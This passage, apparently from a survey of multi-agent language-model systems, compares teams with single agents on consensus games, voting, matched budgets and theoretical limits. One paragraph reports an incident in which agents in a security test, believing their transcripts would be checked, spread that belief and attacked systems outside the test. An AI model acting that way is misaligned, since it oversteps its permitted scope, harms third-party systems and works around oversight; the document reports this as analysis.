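Average accuracy, the share of agents with the right final answer, was highest with 16 agents and declined in larger groups. The table shows the percentage of games that ended each way. Each range covers the results under different cutoffs for what counts as a consensus or a split. The remaining games ended with no clear camps.

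| Agents | Correct consensus | Wrong consensus | Split between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53 | 26–34 | 13–24 |
| 16 | 50–53 | 0–11 | 18–45 |
| 64 | 37–42 | 0–5 | 34–55 |
| 128 | 38–41 | 0 | 57–60 |

Small groups often agreed on the wrong country. Large groups almost never did, but they often split between the right country and one with a similar flag. This change is clear, but the decline in correct consensus beyond 16 agents is less certain. Each group size had only about 40 games, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

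Pavlova and Tanaka attribute the splits to misleading evidence, which larger groups are more likely to contain. Suppose 20% of pieces point clearly to the right country, 2% point clearly to a rival, and agents with such pieces never change their opinion. In 41% of groups of four, no agent has clear evidence for the right country, so the group may agree on a wrong one by chance. With 16 agents, this falls to 3%, and 72% of groups still have no agent with clear evidence for the rival. With 128 agents, only 8% have no such agent. Most large groups therefore contain agents on both sides that never persuade each other.

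The paper's mathematical model reproduces the shift from wrong consensus to splits, but it produces a peak in accuracy, at 32 agents, only when it includes the mix of evidence measured in each game. One of the model's settings was also chosen because it matched the observed trends. The model therefore plausibly explains the splits, but it is weaker support for an ideal group size.

Corrections also had less effect in larger groups. When the researchers gave one agent in eight a piece that clearly identified the flag, average accuracy rose by 40 percentage points in groups of eight but by only about 17 in groups of 128.

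The ideal size also depends on the rules and prompts. In groups of eight where everyone could see all current answers, prompts that told agents to give more weight to others raised accuracy from 0.54 to 0.81. In pairwise conversations, the strongest version of that advice did worse than a more moderate one, because agents also copied incorrect reports. When a manager made the final decision from the others' reports, its skill mattered even though it saw no part of the flag. GPT-5.4 managers were right 57% of the time and GPT-4o managers about 48%.

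Pavlova and Tanaka compare the game to an incident in July 2026. A few OpenAI agents in a security test read a paper about the test and wrongly concluded that the scoring software would inspect their transcripts and disqualify some solutions. No such check existed, but the belief spread over a shared message board and helped motivate a large attack on systems outside the test. Like an ambiguous piece of a flag, the paper fit a false conclusion, and agents that read the message could not easily check it.

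### A million steps without an error

The strongest counterexample to this is the MAKER system. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). With a 1% error rate per move, a chain of that length would almost certainly fail.

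MAKER used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, and gave each move to a separate agent. The agent received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. Multiple instances answered each step independently until one answer had three more votes than any other, and then the next step began. MAKER also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more often incorrect.

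If each vote is correct with probability *p*, all wrong votes go to a single alternative, and the winner needs a lead of *k* votes, the chance of getting a step right is

P(step) = 1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]

If one vote in 1,000 is wrong, the chance of completing all the moves is practically zero with a lead of one vote, about 35% with a lead of two, and 99.9% with a lead of three. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so reliability remains practical on very long tasks. The actual run had no errors.

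Voting after each move works much better than voting on complete solutions, since it stops errors before another agent can build on them. Two attempts will often agree on a single move but almost never on every move in a solution thousands of moves long, where an early mistake also spoils everything after it.

The puzzle also avoids the problems described in earlier sections. The next agent needs to know only the position of the disks, so a handoff can be short without losing information. The agents work in sequence, so they never edit the same thing at once. Each move has one correct answer, and a program can compare answers exactly. The voters don't see each other's answers, so they can't persuade each other to make a mistake. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) likewise attributes MAKER's reliability to small steps and cross-checking, and notes that its theory doesn't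 cover debate, where messages can be persuasive but wrong.

MAKER also benefited from nearly independent errors. In a preliminary test, two runs over 10,000 sampled steps never failed on the same step. The full run, however, contained a few unusually hard steps, one of which needed 18 rounds of voting. Before MAKER discarded suspicious answers, the first two votes were both wrong more often than would be expected if errors were independent.

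Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that this approach fails on a much shorter task, Checkers Jumping, in which two groups of pieces swap places along a line by sliding and jumping. With OpenAI's o4-mini, splitting the task into single moves failed beyond 11 pieces per side, even with voting, although 12 pieces per side require only 168 moves.

The model got most moves right almost every time, but it got a few hard ones wrong more than half the time. On those moves, more votes make the result worse. If the model chooses the correct move 40% of the time and the same wrong move 60% of the time, voting until one move leads by three votes selects the correct move in 23% of cases, and voting until one leads by ten selects it in only 2%. A low average error rate therefore doesn't guarantee that voting will work.

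Pushkin and Abbé improved the results by having the model plan eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed. A wrong move can look reasonable on its own but lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. With this change, o4-mini solved puzzles with up to 13 pieces per side. Agents therefore need enough shared context to notice mistakes, even when short contexts make individual steps more reliable. The hard moves also differed considerably between models, so a mixed group might overcome some of them.

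Many useful tasks don't come with steps like the ones MAKER's agents followed. Those agents received a correct strategy, whereas a research team has to decide what to investigate. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one. They leave insight largely to future work, apart from promising early tests on multiplying large numbers. They also leave open which important problems people or models can divide into small enough steps.

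Steps can also depend on each other even when they are easy to separate. In the shop example, agents could vote on each change separately and get both right, but the merged program would still print the wrong total. Voting would catch this error only if the task included a step that checked the merged program.

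## When a team beats a single agent on the same budget

Votes, reviews and debates all use tokens, so a team may outscore a single agent only because it uses more of them. Suppose an agent solves 60% of a set of programming tasks, and a team that uses twice as many tokens solves 75%. If tests can identify a correct program and the agent's failures are independent across attempts, two attempts by the single agent would solve 84% (1 − 0.4²) with the same number of tokens. The team would then be a poor use of computation, even though it beats one attempt. But if the agent fails on the same tasks every time, a second attempt would still leave it at 60%, 15 points below the team.

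A matched-budget comparison distinguishes these cases by giving the team and the single agent the same budget. The single agent can use its budget for more attempts, longer reasoning or a review of its own work.

### Tokens, calls, money and time

Experimenters can equalize budgets by tokens, model calls, money or elapsed time, and the choice can change which system performs better. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, compared MetaGPT with their own multi-agent system, in which a coordinator assigns work to specialists. Both systems built the same five web applications.

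| Average per application | Wu and colleagues' team | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Required functions completed | 84% | 51% |
| Model calls | 10 | 15 |
| Tokens | 7,637 | 1,896 |
| Time | 136 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Percentage points completed per call | 8.4 | 3.4 |
| Percentage points completed per 1,000 tokens | 11 | 27 |

The new team achieved about two and a half times as much as MetaGPT per call, but only about 40% as much per token. Limiting calls rather than tokens favours agents that write a lot in each call.

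Wu and colleagues also compared their team with Claude Code. Both systems made the same number of calls and used nearly the same number of tokens. The team completed 85.7% of the functions, compared with 82.0% for Claude Code, but took 34% longer. Five applications are too few to establish a 3.7-point difference, and one of the token counts looks wrong because it implies that each system wrote more than 850 lines of working code with 1,174 tokens.

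Token limits also differ in which tokens they count. An agent rereads its instructions and history at each call, so it usually reads far more than it writes. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users*, Yang and Shi (2026) found that a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. They therefore limited only the tokens agents wrote, including hidden reasoning. A limit on all tokens would mostly have penalised the team for giving several agents the same instructions.

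The ratio between the team's budget and the single agent's also changes when it is measured in money, because providers charge different prices for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. In one of Yang and Shi's tests, the team typically wrote 6.1 times as many tokens as the single agent but cost 2.6 times as much.

Elapsed time is the measure most favourable to teams. If four workers running in parallel each need 15 minutes for work that would take one agent an hour, the team can meet a 20-minute deadline that the single agent would miss, even if the team uses somewhat more tokens. The experiments below mostly give teams and single agents equal numbers of tokens or calls, so they are weak evidence about work with a deadline.

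### Nine models on six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues, from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran the most extensive matched comparison so far. The 2026 revision of their study covers 260 configurations, each combining one model, one arrangement and one benchmark. They tested nine models, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both alone and in four kinds of team: independent agents, peers, an orchestrated team, and a hybrid of the last two.

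All arrangements had the same tools and task prompts, and an average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. The researchers also matched the maximum total number of steps, so each agent in a team could take fewer steps than an agent working alone. The table shows the average single-agent score and the relative change for two kinds of team.

| Benchmark | Work | One agent | Orchestrated team | Independent agents |
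|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 0.349 | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 0.318 | +0.2% | −35% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 0.344 | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 0.522 | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 0.629 | −1.2% | −11% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in Minecraft | 0.568 | −50.3% | −70.0% |

Teams of peers did best on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). Across all benchmarks and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%, so gains and losses almost cancelled out.

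The traces help explain the two extremes. To craft a stone wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. An orchestrated team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. The lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did necessary work. In the financial analysis, one agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effects on operations. A single agent did these tasks one after the other and covered less.

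Software joined the independent agents' outputs without a vote, a test or any comparison, a handicap that many real systems avoid. The agents' losses therefore don't apply to best-of-N, which selects one output from several.

It is also unclear how closely the budgets matched. Kim and colleagues report nearly equal average success for single agents (0.466) and orchestrated teams (0.463). With equal token use, success per 1,000 tokens would also be nearly equal, but the reported figures are 67.7 for single agents and 21.5 for orchestrated teams. The teams therefore probably used about three times as many tokens, and the budgets were matched on only part of that total. If so, the teams' gain in finance could partly reflect the extra tokens, and their losses in planning occurred despite them.

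A budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens may be too small for a team to show its strengths. Three agents would have 1,600 tokens each and would use some of those for messages. On a longer job, the overhead of dividing the work might be a smaller share of the total. The researchers also used the same prompts throughout, without tuning them for each model, which may have lowered the teams' performance.

### The error factors of 17.2 and 4.4

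Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 7.8 for peers, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for orchestrated teams. They attribute the low figure for orchestrated teams to the orchestrator checking the workers' results before combining them.

These factors don't compare numbers of wrong answers. The study has a separate measure for that:

task-level error factor = (1 − team score) / (1 − solo score)

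Independent agents scored 0.370 on average and single agents scored 0.466, so the factor is (1 − 0.370) / (1 − 0.466), or about 1.2. Kim and colleagues give a general range of 1.1 to 1.3.

Kim and colleagues estimate the larger factors by analysing the tokens in each trace. They define these factors as a measure of the extra computation that coordination failures cause, but the main text gives no formula. The highest value, for independent agents, is also hard to reconcile with the definition, because these agents never communicate and the researchers recorded no coordination failures among them.

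The scores listed beside these factors match the averages for four of the six benchmarks. Over all six, the single-agent average would be about 0.456, not 0.466. The factors may therefore also come from the smaller set, although the study presents them as results for all six. The trace-level factor did not significantly predict performance by itself (p = 0.658). The claim that central checking limits errors is plausible, but the factors of 17.2 and 4.4 are weak evidence for it.

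### How well the results predict new cases

The researchers fitted a regression model to predict a configuration's score from the language model's general ability, the number of agents and tools, the single-agent score and several measures of coordination. In cross-validation, it explained 37.3% of the variance in scores. A simpler version that used only general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0%, so the measures of messages, overhead and error added very little.

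The model was better at ranking arrangements. It picked the best one for 87% of the held-out configurations, compared with 54% for a rule based on ability alone. But those configurations came from benchmarks that were also in the model's training data. When the researchers held out an entire benchmark, the model predicted its scores poorly.

Some findings also weakened as the study grew from four benchmarks to six. On the first four, the combination of high overhead and many tools strongly predicted low scores (coefficient −0.162, p < 0.001). On all six, the coefficient shrank to −0.033 and was no longer significant (p = 0.211), and it may change again if more benchmarks are added.

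### The 45% threshold

The most widely usable result is a rule for deciding when to use a team. Kim and colleagues conclude that additional agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. The figure comes from two terms of the regression. If *s* is the single-agent score, measured in standard deviations from its average, the effect of more agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236*s*

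This is zero at *s* = 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. The idea behind the rule is that an agent that already solves 90% of its tasks leaves at most 10 points to gain, but a team still has to use part of its budget on messages.

The threshold is much less certain than a single figure makes it look. The first coefficient has a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so even its sign is unknown. The second is significant in the basic analysis (p = 0.004) but not after correcting for the configurations coming from only six benchmarks. Kim and colleagues nevertheless call the threshold their most robust finding, because the single-agent score itself remains significant after the correction. But that term is positive, which means that systems score higher where a single agent scores higher, and this would be true even if teams always helped.

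The researchers also tested the rule on the 16 combinations of model and benchmark in SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, and it correctly predicted a gain or loss in 15. For each combination, they used the best of four kinds of team and only 20 tasks, so individual scores were uncertain by about 20 percentage points. The averages in the table include exceptions to the rule in both directions. Peers gained on WorkBench, where a single agent already scored 63%, and orchestrated teams lost on Terminal-Bench, where a single agent scored 34%.

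Yang and Shi identify another problem with such checks. A team's gain is its score minus the single-agent score, so a lucky run by the single agent raises the baseline and lowers the gain at the same time. Plotting gains against baselines therefore produces a downward slope even if ability makes no difference:

measured slope = λ*b* − (1 − λ)

Here, *b* is the true slope and λ is the share of the variation in single-agent scores that reflects real differences. If *b* is zero and λ is 0.8, the measured slope is still −0.2.

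### Teams that serve customers

Yang and Shi tested the rule in conversations with customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with a language model playing the customers. In the team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent looked up and changed records, and a third advised on company policy. The single agent did all three jobs in one context. The researchers ran about 7,950 conversations with six models.

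They first ran the single agent without a token limit, then set the team's budget at four times the 75th percentile of tokens written per conversation. This was generous, since the longest single-agent conversation in the initial runs reached only 3.85 times the 75th percentile.

The team still lost in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed the researchers' basic technical checks, and tied in the other. The average loss across the 13 was 28 percentage points (95% confidence interval 12 to 44). Conversations in which the team ran out of tokens accounted for 74% of that loss.

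The next table covers the three combinations in which a single agent scored about 45% or less. The last column gives results for a single agent that planned and reviewed each step, with the same token limit as the team.

| Model and business | Single agent | Team | Team without a limit | Single agent with planning and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, telephone | 32.7% | 19.3% | 22.7% | 27.3% |
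| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, telephone | 34.0% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5-nano, airline | 42.7% | 45.3% | 44.0% | 45.3% |

The 45% rule predicts gains in the first two rows, but the team lost in both. Without a token limit, Gemini's team matched the single agent by writing 5.5 times as much. The planning agent also wrote about five times as much as the ordinary single agent, but did not do detectably better.

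With the Gemini model, the planning agent scored three times as high as the team, although both had the same limit and used similar amounts. This gap can't be clearly attributed to dividing the work, because the team had a serious design fault. Its orchestrator never saw the definitions of the tools that the second agent used, and only 25% of its instructions to change a record went through exactly as written. Some instructions referred to tools that did not exist. In a small trial, showing the orchestrator the definitions raised the share to 72% (13 of 18 instructions), but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment with this fix.

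The choice of simulated customer also mattered. When GPT-4.1 played the airline's customers instead of GPT-5.2, the GPT-5-nano team beat the single agent by 10 points. The results are therefore good evidence that the 45% rule can fail in a new setting, but weaker evidence that a well-designed team would lose there. The estimated slope was too uncertain to show whether teams lose more as models improve.

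### Equal thinking on questions that combine facts

Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and five kinds of team the same number of thinking tokens on multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. According to Yang and Shi's summary, the single agent was best or tied for best at every budget except the smallest. Multi-hop questions seem better suited to a team than customer conversations, which are hard to divide in advance because the customer reveals information one message at a time.

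The two experiments divided the budget differently. Tran and Kiela gave each part of the team a fixed portion, so an agent that finished early could not pass its unused tokens to one that needed more. Yang and Shi let all agents draw on one pool, which is more favorable to the team, but the team still lost to the single agent.

A simple vote is also hard for a team to beat. Yang and Shi cite work by Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in which automatically designed teams mostly did worse than a vote among five answers from one model, despite costing up to ten times as much. An advanced mathematics test was an exception. The vote does well, even though errors in its answers are correlated, because none of the budget goes to messages.

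### Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which coordinated agents found far more software vulnerabilities than independent ones. Anthropic gave the 45 coordinated agents the same instruction to search 15 open-source projects for them. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent decided whether each reported vulnerability was new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to particular sections of the code.

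| Claude Mythos Preview | Vulnerabilities | Tokens | Vulnerabilities per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million | 3.2 |
| Coordinated agents | 266 | 27 million | 9.9 |

The coordinated agents found nearly 13 times as many vulnerabilities with about four times as many tokens. But they could search anywhere, while the independent agents had instructions to stay within each project's core code. Roughly half of the 266 vulnerabilities were outside that core.

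Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per vulnerability when it counts only the core code, and a rough calculation supports this. The coordinated agents found vulnerabilities at a fairly constant rate, so in 6.5 million tokens they would have found about 64, about 32 of them in the core, compared with 21 for the independent agents. With only one reported total for each method, that difference is too small to establish an advantage.

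Much of the apparent benefit of coordination may therefore come from the freedom to choose where to look. Independent agents could have the same freedom, although without a forum they might all search the same places. The two groups found only 12 of the same vulnerabilities, so the much larger coordinated search missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found. The coordinated agents also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of search, but the experiment did not measure the effect of this separately.

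### More agents and larger budgets

A comparison at one budget can miss a team that needs more agents or tokens to do well. Kim and colleagues tested two Gemini models in teams of one to nine agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while orchestrated teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five. These results seem to conflict with their estimate that, on a fixed budget, each agent can do too little reasoning once a team has more than three or four agents.

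Wu and colleagues had teams of up to 32 agents build eight kinds of web application and counted the tokens they used. Average token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight, which the researchers call the optimal size, but total token use kept rising with team size. For example, if one agent needs 100,000 tokens and eight agents need 60,000 each, the total rises to 480,000 even though the average falls by 40%. This test did not measure the quality of the applications, so it can't show whether using eight agents is worth the extra tokens.

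*WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) gives a better example of a team that makes use of a large budget. Its agents write programs together with mathematical proofs that the programs meet their specifications. The Lean proof checker accepts or rejects each proof, so it catches any false claim of success.

The system writes a program and splits the proof of its correctness into subgoals. An automatic solver handles the easy ones, and agents work on the others in parallel. If an agent concludes that its subgoal can't be proved, it can ask for a change to the program. The system then revises the program and keeps earlier proofs that still match a subgoal. Later agents can build on this partial progress, whereas a fresh attempt has to start again.

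The researchers tested how long this progress continued by running GPT-5 on Clever, a set of programming tasks with formal specifications. Up to about 1,200 model calls, one run of the team did better than two separate runs that split the same number of calls. For a single agent that revised its work step by step, starting a second attempt became better after only 22 calls.

This doesn't mean the team beat the single agent at 1,200 calls. The next table compares the team with repeated attempts by single agents on Clever and a similar set called Verina. The single agents had 16 attempts of up to 32 calls each, or at most 512 calls in total. The team had 128 agents with up to 8 calls each, or at most 1,024.

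| Model | Verina: single agents | Verina: team | Clever: single agents | Clever: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 57.7% | 53.8% | 46.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 57.7% | 32.8% | 34.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.3% | 51.9% | 59.6% | 41.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.1% | 66.7% | 62.1% | 57.8% |

The team beat repeated single attempts with only one of the four models, Gemini 3 Pro, and by about two points, even though the team could make twice as many calls. Sharing subgoals therefore kept a large budget useful for longer, but not by enough for the team to overtake repeated single attempts with the other three models.

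The team of agents achieved its strongest result on a harder task, using Claude Opus 4.5 and 357 subagents to produce a verified version of Heapsort, a well-known sorting method. The researchers had first divided the method into three parts by hand and written a specification for each. This is evidence that many agents can complete a large proof once someone has found a good way to divide it, but Gloeckle and colleagues report no single-agent run on the same three parts.

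### Which tasks favour a team

The best-supported sign that a team will help is that the task has separable parts. Kim and colleagues gave Finance Agent and PlanCraft nearly the same complexity score (0.407 and 0.419, on a scale from 0 to 1), yet orchestrated teams did far better than a single agent on Finance Agent and far worse on PlanCraft. This was because an analyst can study news and company filings in either order, whereas each step in crafting depends on the one before. A developer can often judge this before running anything by asking whether a worker could finish its part without knowing what the others found.

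Teams also do better when work is easy to check, because they can keep what is good and discard the rest. In the Google and MIT study, teams with an orchestrator or discussion among peers made on average 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents. The reduction was largest (31.4%) in financial analysis, where answers are often numbers that another agent can verify. But a single agent can use the same check to choose among repeated attempts, as the WybeCoder results show. A checker favours a team mainly when it can approve parts of the work separately and the team can build on the approved parts.

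A third sign is that the task involves more material than one context can hold. The matched comparisons hardly test this, since trials averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens probably use only a small fraction of a modern context window.

A low single-agent score is the least reliable of these signs. It leaves room for improvement, but a team helps only if it supplies what the single agent lacks. In financial analysis, the single agent ran out of steps before it had covered enough sources, and more agents could cover more. In the telephone company's conversations, the customer held much of the missing information and revealed it one message at a time, so two more agents behind the orchestrator could not get it any sooner.

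## Which limits would remain with ideal agents

Many of the failures described so far involve mistakes that a better agent might avoid, such as leaving a requirement out of a brief or breaking a promise to a partner. An ideal agent would draw every correct conclusion from its context and include nothing unnecessary in its messages. Several mathematical arguments imply that even a team of ideal agents would lose something by dividing its work. Their premises differ, and some prove less than they seem to.

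### Work that has to wait

Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, limits how much faster several processors can finish a fixed job. Suppose one agent needs one unit of time for a task, and a fraction *f* of the work can run in parallel. Then *n* agents need

time = (1 − f) + f/n

If 90% of the work can run in parallel, a group of any size can finish at most ten times as fast as one agent, because the other 10% takes as long as before. More skilled agents would finish that 10% sooner, but so would a single agent of the same skill.

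The law treats coordination as free. A simple extension adds a delay *c* for each extra agent, for example because a lead agent has to write one more brief and read one more result:

time = (1 − f) + f/n + c(n − 1)

The table uses f = 0.9 and c = 0.005. Both numbers are illustrative, not measurements.

| Agents | Possible pairs | Speed-up with free coordination | Speed-up with a delay per agent |
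|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 13 | 78 | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 8.5 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 9.2 | 1.7 |

With the delay, the team is fastest at about 13 agents, and with more than 180 it is slower than one agent. Fred Brooks described the same pattern among human programmers in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Brooks's law holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later, partly because experienced staff have to train the newcomers and partly because *n* people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If each pair of agents in the example caused the delay of 0.005, the team would be fastest with six agents, at 3.1 times the speed of one, and with 19 it would be slower than one agent.

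Amdahl's limit holds however capable the agents are, as long as the amount of work is fixed and part of it must be done in sequence. The delay per agent is an assumption about how the team is organised, so it doesn't establish a limit for teams organised differently. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* compares measured completion times with Amdahl's law. The speed-up stayed significantly below the limit even on highly parallel tasks, so real teams lose time to more than the sequential work. We can't tell from this comparison how much of that additional time better agents would save.

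### An agent that sees everything

A different argument concerns the quality of the result. It goes back to the economist Jakob Marschak's theory of teams from 1955, and Sun and colleagues apply it to pairs of language models. It has three premises:

1. The team's answer depends only on the information that its members hold at the start.
2. A single agent has all of this information in its context.
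3. The single agent uses the best possible policy, meaning the best rule for turning that information into an answer.

The single agent could imitate the team by playing every member in turn, using only that member's share of the information each time, and returning the answer the team would have given. This imitation is one of the agent's possible policies, so its best policy scores at least as high as the team, and the coordination gap can't be negative.

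Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, reach the same conclusion from information theory. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* the full context and *M* the messages that agents derive from it. The mutual information I(Y;C) measures how much knowing *C* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. Since the agents produce *M* from *C* alone,

I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M)

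A summary can lose information about the answer but can't add any. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, prove a similar result for teams with any number of layers. They add that the result holds only when one agent can read everything, and that hierarchies are useful because one agent often can't.

The argument shows that a team of ideal agents can't do better than a single agent with all the information, but it doesn't show how much worse the team does, and the gap may be zero. If two ideal agents can exchange messages of any length, each can send the other everything it knows, so both have the full information. Often they can send much less. For example, two agents scheduling a meeting only need to find one hour when both are free, which they can do without sharing their full calendars. In such cases, coordination still takes time and tokens,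 but the final answer can be as good as a single agent's.

Each premise can fail in practice. Real models don't use the best possible policy, which is why two strong models did better in pairs than alone on the constraint puzzles. *PACE* (2026), which tries to separate the effects of coordination, repeated sampling and longer reasoning, states that Tran and Kiela's result holds only if a single agent reasons equally well over a longer context. If the agent doesn't, a short summary can be more useful than the full text, even though it contains less information. The material may also be too long to fit in any one context.

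The first premise fails when agents search the web or run programs, because they learn new facts as they work. A single agent could make the same searches one after another, but it would take longer. The argument is therefore strongest for ideal agents with unlimited contexts, who could also share everything with each other.

### Identical views that require different actions

Suppose a shipping agent has to send a parcel and has two addresses for the customer, who may have moved from the first to the second. Only a colleague's notes record whether the customer moved. The shipping agent's context is the same in both cases, so however well it reasons, it will choose the same way.

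Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, gives an exact condition for this kind of failure. Let C(x) be the set of valid actions in situation *x*. An agent can guarantee a valid action if and only if, for every view it might have, all the situations that produce that view share at least one valid action:

C(x₁) ∩ C(x₂) ∩ … ≠ ∅

In the parcel example, the sets "send to the first address" and "send to the second address" have nothing in common. If the agent may also hold the parcel and ask, that action is valid in both situations and the problem disappears. The impossibility therefore depends on what the agent is allowed to do as well as what it knows.

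If *k* situations look the same to an agent and no action is valid in more than one of them, the agent's worst-case chance of success is at most 1/*k*, even if it guesses at random. It chooses each action with the same probability in all *k* situations, so its chances of success across them add up to at most 1. Longer reasoning, more roles and voting can't raise this limit unless an agent observes something new.

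Heng tested this with 40 logs, each listing 60 changes that three teams had made to a shared setting. GPT-6 Sol had to name the setting's current version. It got all 40 right when it could see the last change. With that change hidden, three versions were possible, and it got between 12 and 17 right, about as many as random guessing would. Two-agent teams and majority votes did no better, but adding one sentence that named the current version brought the score back to 40.

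In a follow-up with 80 new logs, Claude Haiku 5.5 solved at most six without this sentence, fewer than the 27 expected from guessing. In 76 cases, it named the version from before the hidden change, as if that change had made no difference. Heng designed these tasks to leave out a decisive fact, so they show how models behave when one is missing but not how often that happens in ordinary work.

The theorem also applies to a single agent with the same information, so the loss it describes comes from dividing work only when another agent on the team has the missing fact. Communication can then solve the problem, and the message may be very short. One yes-or-no answer distinguishes two addresses, and four can distinguish ten situations. An ideal agent would still need to find out that its teammate has the answer, or the teammate would need to know that the answer matters.

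### Correct parts that do not fit together

Parts of the work can also conflict when the agents together have all the necessary facts. Heng gives the example of two agents that share a budget of 10. Each plans to spend 6, which fits the budget while nothing has been spent, but together they spend 12. In Heng's tests, teams often exceeded a shared limit even when they could see the running total, because no one had the job of enforcing it.

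Two ideal agents sharing a budget of 10 could avoid overspending by agreeing that each may spend up to 5, but then neither can use what the other leaves unspent. If they instead check with each other before every purchase, they can use the whole budget, but each purchase requires a message and a wait. Both drawbacks may be small.

Checking agents in pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose three agents match the categories of three conference databases. The first database distinguishes "author" from "author of a paper". One agent matches "author" with "writer" in the second database, another matches "writer" with "contributor" in the third, and the last matches "contributor" with "author of a paper" in the first. Each match is plausible, but together they merge two categories that the first database keeps apart.

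Heng tested this with 40 sets of real categories that contained such a conflict. A single agent that saw all the possible matches resolved every conflict. When a separate agent handled each pair of databases, nine of the 40 combined results still contained one. All nine were found by checking the whole network, but none by checking each pair. Real agents can therefore produce conflicts that only a wider check detects, at least in this kind of matching.

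A result from database theory shows that checking each pair of agents is guaranteed to catch every conflict if and only if the overlaps between the agents' work form a tree. The overlaps form a tree when a planner passes work to a programmer, who passes work to a tester. They also form a tree when agents share information only with an orchestrator that holds everything they share. If three agents each share something with the other two, the overlaps form a loop, and checking pairs can miss a conflict.

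The structure of the overlaps also determines how expensive an exact check is. For *n* variables with *d* possible values each, the standard method takes on the order of

n · dʷ⁺¹

steps, where *w* measures how densely the variables depend on each other. Suppose each agent chooses one of ten values. For 100 agents in a chain, *w* is 1 and the formula gives 10,000. For five agents who all depend on each other, *w* is 4 and it gives 500,000. Heng concludes that the cost depends on how agents interact, not on how many there are. But a single agent would have to satisfy the same constraints, so much of this cost belongs to the task and not to the division of labour.

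### Many weak agents or one strong agent

A developer with a fixed budget can give all of it to one agent or spread it over many. Liu and colleagues ask when spreading it gives better answers to yes-or-no questions. Their theory uses six quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β | How fast one agent improves with more computation |
| γ | How much of a vote's value survives a message, which increases with the message's length |
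| ρ | How strongly the errors of agents in the same group are correlated |
| W | How many tokens one agent can read |
| b | How many messages each coordinator reads |
| B | The total budget |

If all agents report to one coordinator, the coordinator's context window limits the size of the team. A coordinator that can read 200,000 tokens has room for at most 100 messages of 2,000 tokens. In a tree of coordinators, each one reads only *b* messages, takes a majority vote and reports the result to the next layer. This avoids the limit, but each layer can lose information.

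The theory measures an agent's edge over chance, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. An agent that is right 52.5% of the time has an edge of 0.05. When the edge is small, one layer of the tree multiplies it by approximately

α = γ[ρ + (1 − ρ)g]

Here, *g* is the gain from a majority vote among *b* independent agents (1.875 for five agents). If α is 1 or less, the edge shrinks with every layer and a deep tree ends up no better than guessing. If α is above 1, the edge grows up to a ceiling. This sudden change at α = 1 is the phase transition in the paper's title.

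A tree that improves with size can still be worse than one agent with the same budget. While the edge is small, it grows in proportion to Nˢ for a tree with *N* agents at the bottom, where

s = log α / log b

A single agent's edge grows in proportion to Bᵝ, so the tree can gain on it only if *s* exceeds β. Even then, the budget must be large enough to make up for what the messages use.

For example, with b = 5, γ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.3, α is about 1.45 and *s* is about 0.23. A tree with 125 agents at the bottom then raises accuracy from 52.5% to about 57.6%. A single agent with 125 times the computation would reach about 60.6% if β is 0.3, but only 54.1% if β is 0.1. If poorer messages lower γ to 0.6, α falls to 0.97 and the tree is less accurate than one of its agents working alone.

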